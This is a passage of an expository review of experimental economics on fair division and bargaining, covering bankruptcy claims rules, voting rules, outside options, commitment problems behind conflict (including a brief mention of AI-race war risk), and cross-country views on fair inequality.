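The proportional rule was the most popular choice in all six situations, but only 16 percent of the students chose it every time. Support for equal awards was highest when the claimants were sons, perhaps because Spanish tradition divides a large part of an estate equally among the children. Support for equal losses was highest when the claimants were charities, whose claims reflected their social importance, and taxpayers, where the rule takes proportionally less from people with low incomes. Herrero and colleagues mention an earlier survey about health care that also found a slight preference for equal losses. People seem more willing to protect large claims when those claims represent needs.

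Those cases were hypothetical, but in *Fairness in bankruptcy situations* (Cappelen, Luttens and colleagues, 2015), the arbitrators divided money that other people had worked for. The 109 participants, students at a Norwegian business school, spent 31 short rounds on tasks such as adding numbers or copying text. In each round they chose one of five "firms" to work for and earned a 15-kroner claim on it if they met a target. Three of each participant's firms then went bankrupt, with enough money left to pay 35, 50 or 65 percent of the claims. Participants arbitrated cases that did not involve them, and their decisions determined what the claimants took home.

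Cappelen and colleagues estimate that 85 percent of the arbitrators favoured the proportional rule, 12 percent constrained equal losses and 3 percent constrained equal awards. These figures come from a statistical model that assigns each arbitrator one idea of fairness and treats departures from it as noise. The awards were much less uniform. The smaller claimant got half the money in 22 percent of decisions, nothing in 16 percent and all of it in 4 percent. On average, smaller claimants held 30 percent of the claims and received 33 percent of the money.

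The amount left varied across the firms, so we can check whether people change their idea of fairness when there is less to share. Suppose two people have claims of 100 and 300. If 35 percent of the total is left, the constrained equal awards rule gives the smaller claimant half the money, and the constrained equal losses rule gives that person nothing. If 65 percent is left, the smaller claimant gets 38 percent under the first rule and 12 percent under the second. The proportional rule gives that person 25 percent in both cases. In the experiment, the smaller claimant's share did not vary significantly with the amount left, which is consistent with most arbitrators thinking in proportions. Kristof Bosmans and Erik Schokkaert studied preferences about cuts in earnings and pensions with a questionnaire, which Cappelen and colleagues count among the surveys in which the proportional rule was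 the most attractive.

### Why the results differ

The players in Alicante had money at stake and still converged on the proportional rule, so it is not only neutral people who favour proportional shares. The Alicante players differed from the Vienna negotiators in what they could propose and in who could block an agreement.

In Vienna, both players had the same power to leave each other with nothing, so the smaller claimant had a reason to hold out for something near half. In Alicante, two votes were enough to settle the division, so a player with the smallest claim who insisted on equal awards could not stop the other two from agreeing, and paid the fine. The Alicante players also had to choose one of three rules, none of which was an equal split, while the Vienna players could settle on any figure in between. An arbitrator faces neither problem, because the decision takes effect whether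 or not the claimants like it.

The origin of the claims may also have mattered. In the Norwegian experiment, every 15 kroner stood for a successful round of work. In Vienna, a player who won the quiz by one question got the same claim as a player who won by ten, and the negotiators knew only who had done better. That may have made it seem hard to defend a claim almost four times as large as the other person's. Yet the proportional rule still prevailed in Alicante, where the experimenters assigned the claims, so people can coordinate on claims that nobody earned.

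No study changed these features one at a time. The veto probably matters most, because it explains why people who recognise that the other side deserves more still end up with nearly half.

### Earned claims in a vote

Majority rule removes that veto, and in the voting games without claims, players under majority rule usually left someone out. In *Multilateral bargaining with subjective claims under majority vs. unanimity rule*, Merkel and Vanberg tested whether players would also leave out someone who had helped to earn the money.

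In each game, three students in Heidelberg divided a sum of money that grew by €5 for every point they had earned in a quiz. Most had either one point or three. The computer picked which part of each player's quiz would count, so a high score reflected luck as well as knowledge. Players made proposals and voted on them, and the money shrank by 20 percent whenever a proposal failed. In some groups a proposal needed two votes to pass, and in others it needed all three.

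When everyone had contributed the same number of points, most proposals were equal three-way splits under both rules. Under majority rule, only 11 percent of proposals were for minimum winning coalitions, compared with 66 percent in Miller and Vanberg's similar experiment in Oxford, where nobody had earned the money. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including the cost of delay, but the gap is large. People seem less likely to be excluded when they have contributed, even when everyone contributed the same amount.

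When contributions differed and agreement had to be unanimous, nearly all proposals lay between an equal split and a proportional one. Players tended to favour the principle that gave them more. In groups where one player had earned 60 percent of the points and the other two 20 percent each, the large contributor proposed exactly proportional shares 57 percent of the time, and the small contributors did so about 30 percent of the time.

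Most proposals under majority rule also included everyone, but large contributors did worse. Small contributors offered them an average of 40 percent of the money, compared with 49 percent under unanimity. Two small contributors could outvote one large one, and they used that power to make the division more equal rather than to take everything.

Proposers could have excluded someone without much risk. When contributions were unequal, 91 percent of the proposals that included only as many players as needed to pass were accepted, about the same as for proposals that included everyone. After a failed proposal, the other players retaliated only mildly, cutting their offers to the proposer by an average of 3.5 percentage points. Merkel and Vanberg therefore think that most players included everyone because they thought it was fair. Those who left someone out tended to choose a partner who had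 contributed the same amount as they had, even when the other player had a smaller claim and might have accepted less. An equal split is the obvious division between two such partners, which may have made them easier to deal with.

This restraint weakened with practice. Across all games, 16 percent of majority-rule proposals left somebody out, meaning they offered that person less than 5 percent. In the last four games, 25 percent did. Merkel and Vanberg also describe a similar experiment by Anita Gantner and Regine Oexl, in which more than a third of the later proposals offered someone less than 10 percent. The total in that experiment came from multiplying the players' scores rather than adding them, which made each person's contribution less clear.

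The players in these games did not yet know how they would bargain, so they could not adjust their effort to the voting rule. Andrzej Baranski let people decide how much to invest in a common fund before dividing it by majority vote. People who invested more tended to get larger shares, and people invested nearly as much as was best for the group. In a later experiment, players bargained over the shares before investing, and they invested too little. Expecting others to respect contributions can therefore increase the amount to divide, even without a binding promise.

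### When the claims are in dispute

In most of these experiments, the players knew the size of every claim, but outside the laboratory people often disagree about who contributed what. Karagözoğlu and Riedl (2015), in *Performance Information, Production Uncertainty, and Subjective Entitlements in Bargaining*, gave pairs of players a joint budget that depended on how many quiz questions they had together answered correctly. Some pairs learned which player had done better, though not by how much, and others learned nothing about their relative performance. Each player privately said what division would be fair. The pair then had ten minutes to agree on a division, and if they failed, both got nothing.

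When players did not know who had performed better, their views of a fair division were mostly compatible, and they usually split the money equally. When they did know, the better performers thought they deserved more than the worse performers were willing to concede. Bargaining took longer, players made smaller concessions, and agreements moved away from an equal split. The pairs whose views were furthest apart tended to take the longest. Knowing who had done better gave one player an argument for a larger share, but neither could work out from that how much larger it should be.

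Karagözoğlu and Riedl gave some groups a 75 percent chance that their budget was random rather than based on the quiz. They expected luck to make people feel less entitled, but these players were only slightly less insistent on their share. The chance of a random budget affected how they bargained but did not reliably reduce the influence of their conflicting views. A company that owes part of its success to luck may therefore defend its claim almost as firmly as one that does not.

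Withholding information does not always reduce disagreement, however. Merkel and Vanberg report that Quentin Cavalan and colleagues ran similar experiments in 2022 in which people knew only what the group had produced together. Participants systematically overestimated their own contributions, so their claims were incompatible and they disagreed more. When people are unsure who contributed what, they may treat one another as equals, or each may believe they did most of the work.

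People may also agree on the facts but disagree about which should count. In an experiment by James Konow, two people did the same amount of work for different rates of pay, and someone then divided their combined earnings. Uninvolved people were more likely than the better-paid workers to ignore the difference in rates, which the workers did not control. In a three-person bargaining experiment, Gantner and colleagues found that low contributors were more likely than high contributors to call an equal division fair. The same self-serving bias appeared in the lawsuit experiments, and it can affect which principle people choose as well as how they estimate each party's contribution.

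Disputes of this kind damage some rules more than others. Suppose A and B are dividing 100. A believes the valid claims are 150 for A and 90 for B, while B believes they are 100 for A and 120 for B. If both accept the proportional rule, A expects 62.5 and B expects 54.5, a total of 117. Under constrained equal awards, both expect 50, because each claim is larger than half the total on either account. The parties can therefore agree on an equal division even when their disagreement about the size of the claims prevents them from calculating a proportional division they both accept. This does not help if A thinks B's valid claim is only 10, or that B has no claim at all.

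These experiments provide the least evidence about that last dispute, over whether a party has a right to any share. The experimenters decided whose work or score counted, and the players could argue only about how much it was worth. When one party denies that another has a right to any share, neither an equal nor a proportional split is an obvious point of agreement.

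## Bargaining when outside options are unequal or power is shifting

The Vienna negotiators settled near half largely because either could leave the other with nothing. Outside the laboratory, failed talks seldom hurt both sides equally. One company may be able to survive alone while its partner would close, and one state may expect to win a fight with the other. An equal split may then give the stronger party less than it could get by refusing.

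### Two predictions

Suppose two parties are dividing 100, and without a deal the first would get 40 and the second nothing. If they treat these amounts as disagreement payoffs and split the remaining 60 equally, the first gets 70 and the second gets 30.

The first party's threat to leave is credible only if its outside option is worth more than an equal split. If the option is worth 40, leaving means giving up 50 to get 40, so the second party can ignore the threat and the division stays at 50–50. If the option is worth 60, the first party will leave unless it gets at least 60, so the second party concedes exactly that, for a split of 60–40. Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2016), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, call this rule "deal-me-out". They call splitting the surplus, which would give 80–20 in the second case, "split-the-difference".

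Which rule fits depends on how talks can end. If a deadline or an accident can end them against the parties' wishes, even an option worth 40 raises its holder's share. If talks end only when somebody chooses to leave, an option worth less than the expected deal should make no difference. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested these two predictions in *An Outside Option Experiment*. They found that the second, deal-me-out, performed well compared with the usual method of treating every outside option as a disagreement payoff.

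### How far people use a better fallback

When talks can fail by running out of time, standard theory predicts that the parties will split the difference, each getting its disagreement payoff (what it receives if talks fail) plus half of what remains. A party's share should therefore rise by 5 if its own disagreement payoff rises by 10, and by another 5 if the other party's falls by 10. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, tested this with disagreement payoffs that varied at random between 5 and 45 percent of the total. Players responded only about half as much as predicted. The result held with moderately larger stakes and in both early and late rounds.

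An equal split was always better than no deal in that experiment. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, tested cases where it was not. Their 176 participants in Aberdeen spent five minutes converting strings of letters into numbers, earning 15p for each string. They then bargained in pairs over £10, and if they failed to agree, each got their money from the task instead. One player in each pair had shorter strings to convert, so the two usually earned different amounts. In almost a quarter of the pairs, one player earned more than £5 and would have lost money by accepting half.

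In some pairs, each player made a single silent demand, and in others, the players had two minutes to exchange offers. The table shows how many percentage points a player's share rose when that player's disagreement payoff went up by 10 percent of the total and the other player's went down by the same amount.

| Disagreement payoffs | Predicted | Silent demands | Timed offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–45% of the total (2013) | 10 | about 4 | about 6 |
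| Neither above half (2017) | 10 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| One above half (2017) | 10 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

The 8.2 in the bottom row is statistically indistinguishable from the full predicted response. Equal splits also nearly vanished in that row, where one player could get more than half on their own. They made up 5 percent of agreements in the silent game and 8 percent with timed offers, compared with 54 and 42 percent when neither player could get more than half on their own.

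These results fall between the two rules. Deal-me-out predicts that outside options have no effect while both are worth less than half the total. Players did respond to them, but far less than split-the-difference predicts. However, the equal split lost its influence where deal-me-out implies it should, when one party would rather leave than accept it.

A dislike of inequality could account for the 2013 results. In their later paper, Anbarci and Feltovich doubt it is the whole explanation, since people have no obvious reason to dislike inequality more when they make silent demands than when they exchange offers. But a player who must guess the other's demand has a good reason to choose the safest guess, which is half. They also suspect the description of the game matters. If each player received the disagreement payoff first and the pair then bargained over the rest, they would expect most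 pairs to split the rest equally, which would be the full predicted response with almost the same money at stake. Nobody has run this comparison, but their suspicion fits Chlaß and Miettinen's finding that most players split the whole €12 and ignored the proposer's €2 fallback.

Other experiments that Anbarci and Feltovich review found responses between 45 and 88 percent of the predicted level. In a later test by Feltovich, earning the fallback rather than receiving it by chance increased the response only slightly. Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer found the most extreme restraint in a 1982 experiment that gave one player a fallback worth about four-fifths of the total. Many pairs still split the money equally, at a large cost to that player. But the pairs bargained face to face and had to sign a record of the agreement together, so embarrassment may explain the result better than a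 focal point does.

### Three parties with unequal fallbacks

A better fallback never hurts a party in two-party bargaining, but with three parties it can lead the others to exclude that party because it would require a larger share to agree. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, added disagreement payoffs to the Baron–Ferejohn game. Groups of three divided 100 tokens, and after each failed proposal there was a one-in-three chance that talks would break down and everyone would get their disagreement payoff.

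Suppose those payoffs are 0, 0 and 60. Under unanimity, the theory gives each player their disagreement payoff plus a third of the remaining 40, or about 13, 13 and 73. Under majority rule, a player with no fallback should accept 25, while the player with 60 should hold out for about 37. A weak player who proposes should therefore offer a share to the other weak player, so the strong player gets a share only when proposing. This lowers the strong player's expected payoff to 25, compared with 38 for each of the others.

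The participants were 240 students in Bilbao, who each played 30 games under one of the two voting rules. Their average payoffs, shown below, include games that broke down.

| Disagreement payoffs | Unanimity, predicted | Unanimity, actual | Majority, predicted | Majority, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40 | 13, 33, 53 | 13, 27, 44 | 43, 34, 24 | 33, 32, 30 |
| 0, 0, 60 | 13, 13, 73 | 12, 12, 59 | 38, 38, 25 | 33, 33, 29 |

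A strong fallback clearly helped under unanimity, although a player with a fallback of 60 ended up with slightly less, on average, than if no one had negotiated. Under majority rule a strong fallback brought no advantage, and the disadvantage was statistically significant only for the player with 60. When a player with no fallback made the proposal in those groups, 59 percent of proposals shared tokens only with the other weak player, 6 percent shared them only with the strong player, and the rest included everyone.

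Majority rule could hurt the strong player this much because the vote was binding. A player with a fallback worth 60 tokens had to accept the result, even when it gave them nothing. If a party can ignore the vote and take its fallback, it has something closer to a veto, so the unanimity results are the better guide.

Unequal fallbacks also made unanimous agreement harder. Under unanimity, 46 percent of first proposals passed when all three players had a disagreement payoff of 20, compared with 38 percent when the payoffs were 0, 0 and 60, and 30 percent when they were 0, 20 and 40. Under majority rule, the rate stayed between 77 and 79 percent. Most strong players asked for much less than the theory allows. But when a weak player proposed in the 0, 0, 60 groups, the average offer to the strong player was only 51 tokens, less than that player's fallback of 60. Weak players also rejected offers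 that they could not expect to improve on. With equal fallbacks, a nearly equal three-way split passed 85 percent of the time, while groups with unequal fallbacks had no proposal that was about as likely to pass.

### Why talks can fail when a deal exists

A costly fight leaves less to share, so there should normally be a division both sides prefer to fighting. If A has a 30 percent chance of winning 100 and a fight costs each side 20, fighting is worth 10 to A and 50 to B. Any division that gives A between 10 and 50 is better for at least one side and worse for neither. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states nevertheless fail to agree on such a division, and considered three reasons.

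- **Private information.** Each side knows more than the other about its own strength and resolve, and gains by exaggerating both. A side that really is strong cannot easily prove it, because a weak one would make the same claims.
- **Inability to commit.** Both sides would be better off if they kept an agreement, but one of them will later have both the power and the incentive to break it.
- **Indivisible stakes.** Both sides want something that loses its value when they split it, such as a holy site.

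Fearon thought the third reason, that the prize can't be divided, was the weakest. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that most conflicts involve several issues, so one side can take the indivisible prize and concede on something else. The two sides can also draw lots for it.

Focal points help parties choose among agreements that every party would keep. When one side cannot commit, there may be no such agreement.

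### Experiments on shifting power

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, turned Fearon's commitment problem into a laboratory game. In each round, player A proposed how to split a dollar with player B, who accepted or rejected the offer. A rejection cost each player 20 cents and started a lottery, which represented a war. The winner took the whole dollar in that round and in every later one. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30 percent in the first round and 70 percent from then on. After each round, the game had a 70 percent chance of continuing in some sessions and a 30 percent chance in others.

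When the probability of continuing is 70 percent, the rounds are worth about $3.33 in total on average. If B fights at once, B has a 70 percent chance of winning that money and pays 20 cents, so B can expect $2.13. If B waits, A grows stronger and needs to offer only 24 cents a round, because B could do no better by fighting then. Even if A hands over the entire first dollar, B can expect only $1.56 from peace. A self-interested B therefore fights in the first round, whatever the offer.

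Both players lose by fighting, since both would do better if A gave B between 64 and 76 cents in every round. But A cannot guarantee those payments after the first round. When the probability of continuing is only 30 percent, the future matters less. Fighting is then worth 80 cents to B, and B should accept any first offer of at least 73 cents.

The general condition for a fight is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where δ is the probability that the relationship continues, p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c is B's cost of fighting. The condition is easier to satisfy when the relationship is expected to last longer. This is the opposite of the usual finding in repeated games, where people cooperate more when they expect to meet again.

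Tingley ran each version with 36 students, who played everyone in their session twice. In the second set of games, B rejected 63 percent of first offers when the game was likely to continue and 51 percent when it was not. The difference is in the predicted direction but statistically weak (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test). It is clearer among offers of at least half, of which B rejected 61 percent when the game was likely to continue and 45 percent when it was not.

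The theory predicts that nobody will fight in the shorter game, yet about half of the pairs did. Low offers explain some of this, since A offered an average of 63 cents when a self-interested B should have rejected anything below 73. The experiment shows that people fight more when the coming shift matters more, but not how much they would have fought without a shift, because A grew stronger in both versions.

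Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, isolated the commitment problem and found that it sharply increased conflict. When power was about to shift, adding private information made no significant difference. In these games, at least, distrust of the other side's future conduct caused more conflict than uncertainty about its current strength.

B's reasoning in Tingley's game assumes that A will fully exploit its new strength, but the experiments on disagreement payoffs give some reason to doubt this. If B expected an equal split in every later round, accepting the whole first dollar would be worth about $2.17, slightly more than fighting. A shared expectation of equal splits could then substitute for a promise from A. That expectation would be fragile, because A could offer less at any time, and the equal split lost most of its influence in Aberdeen once one player could do better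 alone.

### From money to control

Parties can divide money however they like, and in most of these experiments winning more of it did not make a player stronger in the next negotiation. Control over an organisation, a territory or a technology may differ in both respects. Two parties cannot each make the final decision on the same question, and the one that does can appoint allies, rewrite procedures or withhold information, and so enter the next negotiation in a stronger position. In Tingley's game, A grew stronger whatever the players agreed, whereas an agreement about control can itself cause the shift in power.

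No experiment described here had people divide this kind of control. In the closest ones, the repeated committees, members who could keep the right to propose, or who held the only veto, came to dominate the budget. Both results suggest that a small procedural advantage can compound. The LessWrong essay goes much further, arguing that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as states approach advanced AI. It infers this from Fearon's theory, and laboratory games over a few dollars cannot establish how large the risk is.

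The usual reply is that control is a bundle of rights the parties can separate. They can give each other votes, require unanimous consent for some decisions, put different parties in charge of different subjects, or pay whoever gives up authority. Each option makes a deal easier to construct, but some divide control less than they seem to.

Parties who converge on a proportional split of votes have not yet settled who decides, because that also depends on the voting rule. If one party holds 60 percent of the votes and the other holds 40, a simple majority rule gives the first party all the control, while a two-thirds rule gives each party a veto.

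A veto lets its holder block decisions that would make it worse off, but it cannot make the others act. It also tends to favour the party with the best fallback, as it did in Bilbao, where unequal fallbacks also slowed agreement. Equal vetoes do not give the parties equal influence if one of them gains the most when nothing changes.

Experimental evidence supports side payments. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* describes a study by Christiansen and colleagues in which three-person committees chose a single policy, and each member preferred a different one. When members also had money to divide, first proposals passed much more often and the committees were generally better off. The money also shifted the average policy towards one of the extremes. Members could evidently trade influence over a policy for cash, although the policy they chose gave no one more power in a later vote.

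When control brings later power, the timing of the payment matters. In the longer version of Tingley's game, A and B would both do better than by fighting if A gave B the first dollar and between 57 and 97 cents more at the start, even if A exploited its strength in every later round. A would need to have the extra money already or borrow it against future gains, and the rules of the experiment allowed neither. A promise to pay later would bring back the original problem, because A could break it after becoming stronger.

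Drawing lots and taking turns can each make the allocation of an indivisible prize fair in advance, but both depend on the parties complying later. The loser of a draw must accept the result, and the party that goes first must hand over control when its turn ends. If holding control makes a party strong enough to refuse, the other party has reason to object before the first turn begins.

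## How division rules differ across cultures and countries

Most participants in these experiments were students at Western universities. Much of what people expect others to notice is learned from the society they live in. Two strangers may fail to agree because each finds a different division obvious.

### Ultimatum offers around the world

Researchers have run the ultimatum game in more places than any other bargaining experiment. Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers in a 2004 meta-analysis. The average offer was 40 percent of the total, and responders rejected 16 percent of offers. *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game* still cites the 40 percent figure as typical. Offers did not differ clearly between regions, but rejection rates did, and standard measures of national culture explained almost none of that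 difference.

Most of those results came from industrial societies. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist, had run the game with Machiguenga farmers in the Peruvian Amazon and found much lower offers. He and a group of anthropologists and economists then ran it in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and published the results in 2001. The sums were usually worth at least a day's wages, and the players did not know whom they were playing with.

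Mean offers ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga rejected only one offer, although most of their offers were below 30 percent. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes rejected offers of more than half. In those societies, accepting a large gift obligates the recipient to the giver, so recipients can see a generous offer as a bad deal.

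*Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) notes that players in all 15 societies departed substantially from pure self-interest. Individual characteristics did not predict how they played, but two features of their societies did: market integration, meaning how much people buy and sell, and how much they gain from working with people outside the family. For example, Lamalera's whalers hunt in large crews and divide the catch by detailed rules, while Machiguenga families mostly work alone.

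Some players seem to have treated the game as a version of something they already knew. When Orma herders in Kenya played a related game about contributing to a common fund, they called it the "harambee game", after the local custom of collecting money for projects such as schools. Such a custom can work like a precedent, from which people can infer what others will probably do.

People can make low offers and still share such an expectation. Machiguenga proposers offered little and responders accepted it, so hardly any money went to waste. They behaved as if they shared a convention that favours the proposer. Offers were also low among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, but responders rejected about a quarter of them, so the Hadza did not appear to share such a convention.

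### The dispute over markets and religion

A second project, which Henrich and colleagues published in 2010, measured market integration by the share of calories that households bought rather than hunted, gathered or grew. People in societies that bought more of their food tended to divide money more evenly with strangers. This link held even when the recipient could not punish a low offer, and it did not depend on income, wealth, education, community size, sex or age. Henrich and colleagues think that regular trade with strangers requires norms of fair treatment, which people come to follow even when nobody can enforce them. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, which reviews both projects, counts 24 societies between them.

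Such a correlation could also arise if fair-minded people moved closer to markets. A later study of 57 communities in Ethiopia makes that less likely, because customary land rights tied people to where they lived. Markets may also have spread more easily where people already treated strangers fairly. That is harder to rule out, and Henrich and colleagues' theory includes the possibility.

In 2011, the anthropologists Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace also objected that most of the earlier work had sampled one population per society, so it could not separate culture from local conditions. They ran two tests in 16 villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of central India. Villagers could contribute money to a common fund in one test and chose how much salt to take for themselves in the other. The villages differed about as much as whole societies had in earlier studies, and demographic factors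 such as village size explained part of the difference. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues defended the cultural explanation in *Culture does account for variation in game behavior* (2012).

Neither side denies that people in different places behave differently. But if villages within one society vary as much as Lamba and Mace found, nationality or ethnic group is a poor guide to what a person will expect. In 2017, *Fair Topologies* still described the cause of the differences as an open question. The study used computer simulations to test whether the structure of social networks could produce them.

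The evidence on religion is weaker. In the 2010 project, members of a world religion (Christianity or Islam) made more equal offers in some games but not all. An experiment among the Ik, a people in Uganda, tested one possible mechanism by reminding some players of spirits who punish the selfish. *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* reports that neither this reminder nor being told that the recipient was needy significantly changed how much players gave on its own, but players who heard both gave more than the control group. The sample was small, but the result suggests that religious beliefs may influence a division mainly when people think the beliefs apply to the situation.

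### Three views of fair inequality

Players in the ultimatum game usually divide money that neither of them earned. Almås and colleagues distinguish three views of what is fair when people have earned different amounts.

- **Egalitarian:** differences in pay are unfair whether they come from performance or from luck.
- **Meritocratic:** differences that come from performance are fair, and differences that come from luck are not.
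- **Libertarian:** both are fair, provided the procedure was fair.

Suppose person i produces aᵢ units and earns a price pᵢ for each, which is outside that person's control. Person j produces aⱼ units at a price of pⱼ, and together they earn X. The fair amount for person i is then:

- X/2 on the egalitarian view
- X · aᵢ/(aᵢ + aⱼ) on the meritocratic view
- X · aᵢpᵢ/(aᵢpᵢ + aⱼpⱼ) on the libertarian view.

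If Ann makes 30 units that sell for $2 each and Ben makes 10 that sell for $4 each, Ann earns $60 and Ben earns $40. An egalitarian would give each $50. A meritocrat would give Ann $75 and Ben $25, because Ann made three-quarters of the units and neither controlled the price. A libertarian would let each keep what they earned.

Meritocrats and libertarians both divide in proportion to claims, but they differ on what counts as a claim. So even people who accept the proportional rule, which neutral judges in the claims experiments mostly favoured, can disagree about whether good luck adds to what someone is owed.

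### Sixty countries

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) measured how common these views are among more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, which hold about 80 percent of the world's population. The polling company Gallup ran the experiment in 2018 with representative samples of at least 1,000 people in each country. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in September 2026.

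Each respondent decided the pay of two real workers who had done a job online. One worker had $6 and the other had nothing, with the amounts adjusted for local prices. The respondent could leave this as it was, move some of the money to give $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to one of three conditions:

- In the luck condition, a lottery had decided who got the $6.
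- In the merit condition, the more productive worker had got it.
- In the efficiency condition, a lottery had decided, but half of any money the respondent moved was lost. The alternatives to leaving the pay alone were $3.60 and $1.20, or $2 each.

The researchers measured inequality by dividing the difference between the two payments by their total. The measure is 1 if one worker keeps everything, 0.5 for either of the middle options, and 0 for equal pay. For two people, it works like the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality in a country.

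In an earlier presentation of the results (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020), respondents left 0.26 more inequality when the difference came from merit than when it came from luck. The cost of redistribution raised inequality by only 0.05, even though equalizing the workers' pay meant losing a third of the money. Players in the bargaining table experiments put efficiency ahead of equality, but nobody had to take less than an equal share to do so. In this study, equalizing pay meant that the better-paid worker lost $4 and the other gained $2.

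The source of inequality mattered almost everywhere, but by very different amounts. The table ranks some of the countries in the 2020 presentation.

| Country | Inequality from luck (1 = accepted least) | Inequality from merit (1 = accepted least) | Effect of merit (1 = largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Canada | 2 | 42 | 1 |
| United States | 28 | 57 | 11 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 | 58 |
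| India | 58 | 36 | 60 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 59 |

Americans and Chinese people were among the most willing to let the better worker keep everything. They differed over inequality from luck, which China accepted more than any other country. The United States was near the middle, and Norway was at the opposite end from China. Ranks can exaggerate small differences between countries with similar results, but Almås and colleagues also conclude that the 60 countries differ mainly over whether inequality from luck is fair.

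Each respondent saw only one condition, so the researchers can't tell which view a particular person holds and instead estimate how common each view is by comparing the groups. Suppose 30 percent of people in the merit condition make the workers equal (the egalitarian share), while 20 percent of those in the luck condition accept the inequality (the libertarian share). The remaining 50 percent are meritocrats, who would accept inequality from merit but not from luck. This calculation assumes that nobody accepts a lucky gain while objecting to an earned one.

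The worldwide shares are close to those in the example. *A global geography of justice*, an Il Sole 24 Ore article about the working paper, reports that about 50 percent of people are meritocratic, 30 percent egalitarian and just under 20 percent libertarian. It puts the meritocratic share above 60 percent in Northern Europe and North America, the libertarian share at 35 to 40 percent in China and parts of East Asia, and the egalitarian share above 45 percent in some African and Latin American countries.

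Those figures are best treated as rough, though the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. The newspaper gives the effect of merit as 0.31 rather than 0.26, and its figure for China is hard to reconcile with AlphaGalileo's press release *Luck or merit?*, which reports that most people in countries such as China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from chance. That would put the libertarian share above half. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway, in *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, that the libertarian view was most common in those two countries.

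Tungodden also said that Norway is a meritocratic country rather than an egalitarian one. However, in an earlier experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, Norway and the United States had similar shares of meritocrats, though Norway had many more egalitarians and the United States had many more libertarians. Merit also made a slightly larger difference to Americans than to Norwegians in that experiment, while the 60-country study found the reverse. When two countries have similar results, their ranking may change from one sample to the next.

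### Why countries might differ

The meritocratic view is more common in richer countries. Across the 60 countries, the correlation between the share of meritocrats and the logarithm of national income per person is 0.62. Almås and colleagues do not claim to know why. People who live under institutions that reward performance may come to think such rewards are fair, or people who already think so may build those institutions.

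The difference between Norway and China extends to how adults treat children. In a follow-up experiment, adults divided a reward between two children who had done a task. *Fair or Unfair?*, an article from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), reports that adults in Shanghai tolerated more inequality than adults in Norway. Adults in both places accepted more inequality when it came from merit than when it came from chance, but the source mattered more in Norway. Adults in Shanghai were also more convinced that children should learn that life is not always fair, and those who strongly believed this accepted more inequality. Some of them may therefore have seen the unequal reward as a useful lesson rather than as fair.

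Views on fair division also vary within countries. In Norway, most fifth graders are egalitarian, but from the seventh grade onwards the meritocratic view is the most common. Fifteen-year-olds from poorer and less educated families are more likely than others to be egalitarian. A national average may therefore not reflect the views of the officials, executives or citizens in a particular negotiation.

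People may also agree about what is fair but disagree about the facts. Respondents around the world generally believed that luck contributes more than merit to inequality in their own country, but not everyone did. *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?* (Folkestad, 2026) explains that two people who both think effort should determine income can still disagree strongly about how much inequality to accept. If one attributes a company's success to skill and the other to luck, they will reach different conclusions from the same meritocratic view.

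### From a fair share to an expected demand

The respondents in the 60-country study were spectators with no personal stake in their decisions. Their choices show what people consider fair in that position, but negotiators also care about their own share.

A formula from Almås and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. Suppose someone is free to divide X between themselves and another person, and no money is lost in the process. They choose their own income, y, to maximise

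y − β(y − m)²/2X,

where m is the amount they think would be fair for them to have, and β is how much they care about fairness. The best choice is y = m + X/β, up to the limit of X. In other words, they take their fair share plus an extra amount, which is smaller the more they care about fairness.

Suppose Ann and Ben again have $100 to divide, and β is 5 for each of them. Both are meritocrats, so they agree that $75 for Ann and $25 for Ben would be fair. Ann would take $95 if she could decide alone, and Ben would take $45 if he could. Together they want $140, although they agree about what is fair. A survey of spectators would record only the fair split, not the amounts Ann and Ben would take for themselves.

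To predict demands in different countries, researchers would therefore need to know how people weigh fairness against their own interest. Almås and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no single study had compared this tradeoff across countries. Researchers would also need to know what people expect of each other. A person in Shanghai who would let a lucky worker keep all $6 might still ask for half when negotiating, because the other side needs their consent. The negotiators in Vienna likewise settled much closer to half than neutral judges thought fair.

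The other party's identity can also change the result. The spectators were deciding between two strangers, while negotiators usually know which country or group they are dealing with. Research in Georgia and Sierra Leone found that people with more exposure to war became more egalitarian towards members of their own group, but not towards outsiders. Someone who prefers equality at home may therefore not offer it to a foreign rival.

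### Players from different countries

A coordination game comes closer to measuring these expectations, because players do well only if they predict each other correctly. Jackson and Xing ran one online with more than 1,000 people, mostly from India and the United States (*Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, 2014). Two players could coordinate on any of three outcomes. Two outcomes were very unequal, each favouring a different player. The third paid both players the same, but the total was slightly smaller.

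Players in India chose strategies that led to unequal outcomes more often than Americans, who more often chose the one that led to equal pay. When the experimenters added a prompt that pointed towards an unequal outcome, players in both countries chose the matching strategy more often, but the effect was stronger in India.

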